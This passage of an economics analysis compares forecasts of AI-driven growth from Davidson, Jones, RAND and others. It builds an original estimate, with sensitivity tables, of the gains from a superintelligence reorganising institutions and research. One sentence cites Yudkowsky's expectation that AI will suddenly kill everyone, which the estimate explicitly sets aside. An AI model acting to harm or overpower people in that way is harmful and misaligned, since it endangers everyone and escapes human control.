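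Davidson (2021) concluded in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". His main argument is that for most of history, more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke from the late nineteenth century because richer families had fewer children, but AI workers could restore it. In an expert survey he cites, every respondent gave at least a 90% chance that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The survey did not prompt them to think about AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could do most human jobs.

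Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion and Charles Jones on weak links, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% annual growth very unlikely. Growth at that rate would make people about 700 times richer in 25 years, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than someone on the edge of starvation. He also doubts that more machines can always produce more of what people want. For example, doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city might worsen traffic without getting anyone to their destination sooner.

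Jones gives institutions more attention than most forecasters do. He writes that most people live in countries where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the leading economies, and sometimes 100 times lower, even though the technology already exists. He thinks bad government is often the reason. He also expects airline owners and pilots to try to block anything that makes aircraft obsolete. These points support both a large M in poor countries and the fear that nobody will achieve it.

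Davidson replied that some growth would need little new infrastructure. If everyone could consume like people who now spend $1 million a year, average world output per person would rise about a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. But some of what rich people buy, such as a house in central London, can't be made available to everyone. He also suggested that AI could advise each worker minute by minute, which is closer to reorganisation. If this advice brought average workers nearer to the best in their trade, M would rise without any change in the law. Davidson thinks that places that restrict AI less would prosper, and that others would then copy them.

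A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 compares economies that let AI act independently with economies that use it only as a tool. Independent AI raises annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points. RAND says this makes those economies nearly four times as large as the tool-only economies by 2045, although a steady gap of 3.8 points would make them only about 2.1 times as large. Averaging over simulations with very different growth rates might explain the discrepancy. RAND assumes that developers solve the safety problems.

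| Forecast | Size | Main assumption | Part due to reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP about 1–1.6% higher after ten years | AI makes a few tasks cheaper | None |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% growth in 2030 | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of tasks | None |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year for 10–15 years | AI is very capable but changes the economy slowly | Not separated |
| Amodei, developing countries | 20% a year | Better decisions and new technology | About half |
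| Amodei, 2026 | 10–15% a year | Powerful AI arrives soon | Not separated |
| Forethought | A century of technology in under ten years | AI research effort grows very fast | Not separated |
| Davidson | Over 30% a year, possibly by 2100 | AI can replace people in production and research | None |

### An estimate for reorganisation alone

The following estimate is original and does not come from any published forecast. It assumes that a superintelligence helps people to reorganise society and science, while the numbers of workers and researchers follow their old paths. Over 20 years,

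added growth = (ln M + 1.5 × ln x) / 20,

where x is TFP after 20 years with better-organised research divided by TFP without it. The 1.5 allows for the investment that higher TFP attracts. The estimates of M already include this investment. The research equation gives an x of 1.015 when m is 1.1, 1.05 when m is 1.35, and 1.185 when m is 2.5, again with λ = 1, φ = 3.1 and ordinary TFP growth of 1% a year.

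The middle value of M for a rich country is 1.2, the gain if reform recovered about a third of the known losses. India stands in for poor countries. Contributions and totals in the table are in percentage points a year, and some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M in a rich country | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| M in a poor country | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
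| m | 1.1 | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Added by reform, rich country | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Added by reform, poor country | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Added by research, both | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| **Total, rich country** | **0.4** | **1.3** | **2.8** |
| **Total, poor country** | **1.4** | **3.0** | **6.4** |

In the middle case, a rich country that would have grown by 2% a year grows by about 3.3% instead, and after 20 years its output is 29% higher than it would have been. A poor country grows 3.0 percentage points a year faster, and its output is 83% higher after 20 years. The rich country's extra 1.3 points are about half of the increase that Moll and Imas think reasonable from AI of every kind. The poor country's gain is about half of what China added during its long boom.

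In the high case, a poor country would grow slightly faster than China did during its boom, for 20 years. This also requires both M and m to reach their highest values. If each had a one-in-ten chance of doing so and they were independent, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. They are probably not independent, because a government that takes a superintelligence's advice on land law may also take its advice on research grants, but the high case is still much less likely than either high value alone.

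If rich and poor countries each produce half of world output, the middle case adds about 2.2 percentage points to annual world growth and the high case adds about 4.9.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Change | Points added in a rich country | Points added in a poor country |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.3 | 3.0 |
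| M from its low to its high value | 0.6 to 1.9 | 1.7 to 5.5 |
| m from its low to its high value | 1.0 to 2.2 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| Only half of the institutional gain arrives within 20 years | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Better research builds up evenly over 20 years | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| φ is 1.6 instead of 3.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In a poor country, M matters about three times as much as m. In a rich country they matter about equally, partly because the range for M is narrow. φ has a large effect on the eventual gain from better research. But when m is only 1.35, φ hardly affects the gain over 20 years, because ideas have not had time to get much harder to find.

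Blocked reform could therefore remove most of the gain in poor countries. If half of these countries rejected institutional reform, the average gain across all of them would fall from 3.0 points to 1.7. Hausmann and colleagues found that fewer than one in five economic liberalisations led to a growth acceleration. If only one in five of a superintelligence's reforms succeeded and the rest had no effect, the average gain would be 0.9 points. That is probably too pessimistic, since a superintelligence should design better reforms than past governments did. But better design doesn't help much when the people in power expect to lose from any reform.

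Overlap between M and m matters less. If a firm adopts new discoveries sooner because it has better managers, the gain might be counted in both. But even if M already included the whole research gain, removing the duplicate would subtract only 0.4 points in the middle case.

A catastrophe would matter much more than any of these. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, which is that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The estimate for reorganisation leaves out such outcomes, so it applies only if superintelligence remains safe enough for people to use.

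### How reform and research affect each other

Adding the two contributions assumes that reform doesn't change the amount of research. Whether it does depends on what research mainly needs. Korinek and colleagues assume that an economy with AI spends the same share of its output on research as one without AI. If reform also left that share unchanged, M = 1.2 would gradually fund 20% more research than otherwise, which would add only about 0.1 points a year over 20 years. If research mainly needs scientists, whose pay rises with everyone else's, the extra spending would add nothing.

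Reform in poor countries could matter more, because many people there who might have become scientists never get the chance. Suppose better schools, universities and laboratories gradually doubled the world's research workforce over 20 years. This would add about 0.6 points a year to growth everywhere if λ were 1, and about half as much if λ were 0.5. The higher figure exceeds the middle estimate of the contribution from better-organised research. Doubling the workforce in 20 years would be fast, since a child who started school in the first year of the reform would only just be finishing a degree at the end.

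Bad institutions can also waste the gains from better research. If building codes ban a new kind of concrete, discovering it doesn't raise output. In a country whose rules keep half of new discoveries out of use, better research would add about 0.2 points a year instead of 0.4.

Research might also improve reforms. A superintelligence could compare the results of thousands of local trials, learn which housing or bankruptcy laws work, and offer better versions to countries that haven't yet reformed. The first trials would still take years, so over a 20-year period this would mostly help governments that reform late.

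The range for M in a rich country is also based on existing institutions. If a superintelligence invented much better ones (M = 2.5) and made research ten times as productive (m = 10), reform would add 4.6 percentage points a year to growth and research 4.0, for a total of 8.6. A rich country would then grow by more than 10% a year for 20 years. But removing every known loss in the United States would raise output by only about 80%, so an M of 2.5 would require about another 40% from institutions that nobody has yet thought of. An m of 10 is four times the highest value that the evidence on research supports. Neither value is impossible, but no existing country or research system shows that it can be reached.

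### What explosive growth would still need

Explosive growth of 30% a year would make world output 190 times its present size after 20 years. Growth of 3% a year would make it 1.8 times its present size, so output would be about 105 times as large with explosive growth as without it. The high case for reorganisation makes world output about 2.7 times as large, so other causes would have to raise it by a further factor of about 40. Even if the invented case with M = 2.5 and m = 10 applied to the whole world, other causes would still have to raise output by a factor of about 19.

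Only a large increase in workers, machines and researchers seems able to fill a gap of that size. According to Epoch AI, growth in GATE passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50–70% of tasks. There would also have to be many more factories and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once production no longer needs human thinking, physical capital such as computers and robots becomes the new limit on growth.

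Single industries could grow explosively well before the world economy did. Noahpinion argues that smooth progress in AI probably wouldn't bring smooth growth, because a technology often raises productivity very quickly once it becomes worth using, and the burst then ends. Suppose an economy has 20 industries of equal size, and each doubles its output in a single year, one after another. The whole economy would take 20 years to double, growing by an average of only 3.5% a year. It would grow explosively only if most of the bursts happened at about the same time.

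Reorganisation might still determine whether automation reaches its potential. Suppose AI-run factories could add 15 points a year to a country's growth, but slow permits and too few grid connections let firms build only a third of them, which adds 5 points. A reform that removed those obstacles would add the other 10, far more than the estimate for reorganisation alone, and economists would probably record most of the gain as investment. Without machines that could do most human work, the same reform would add much less.
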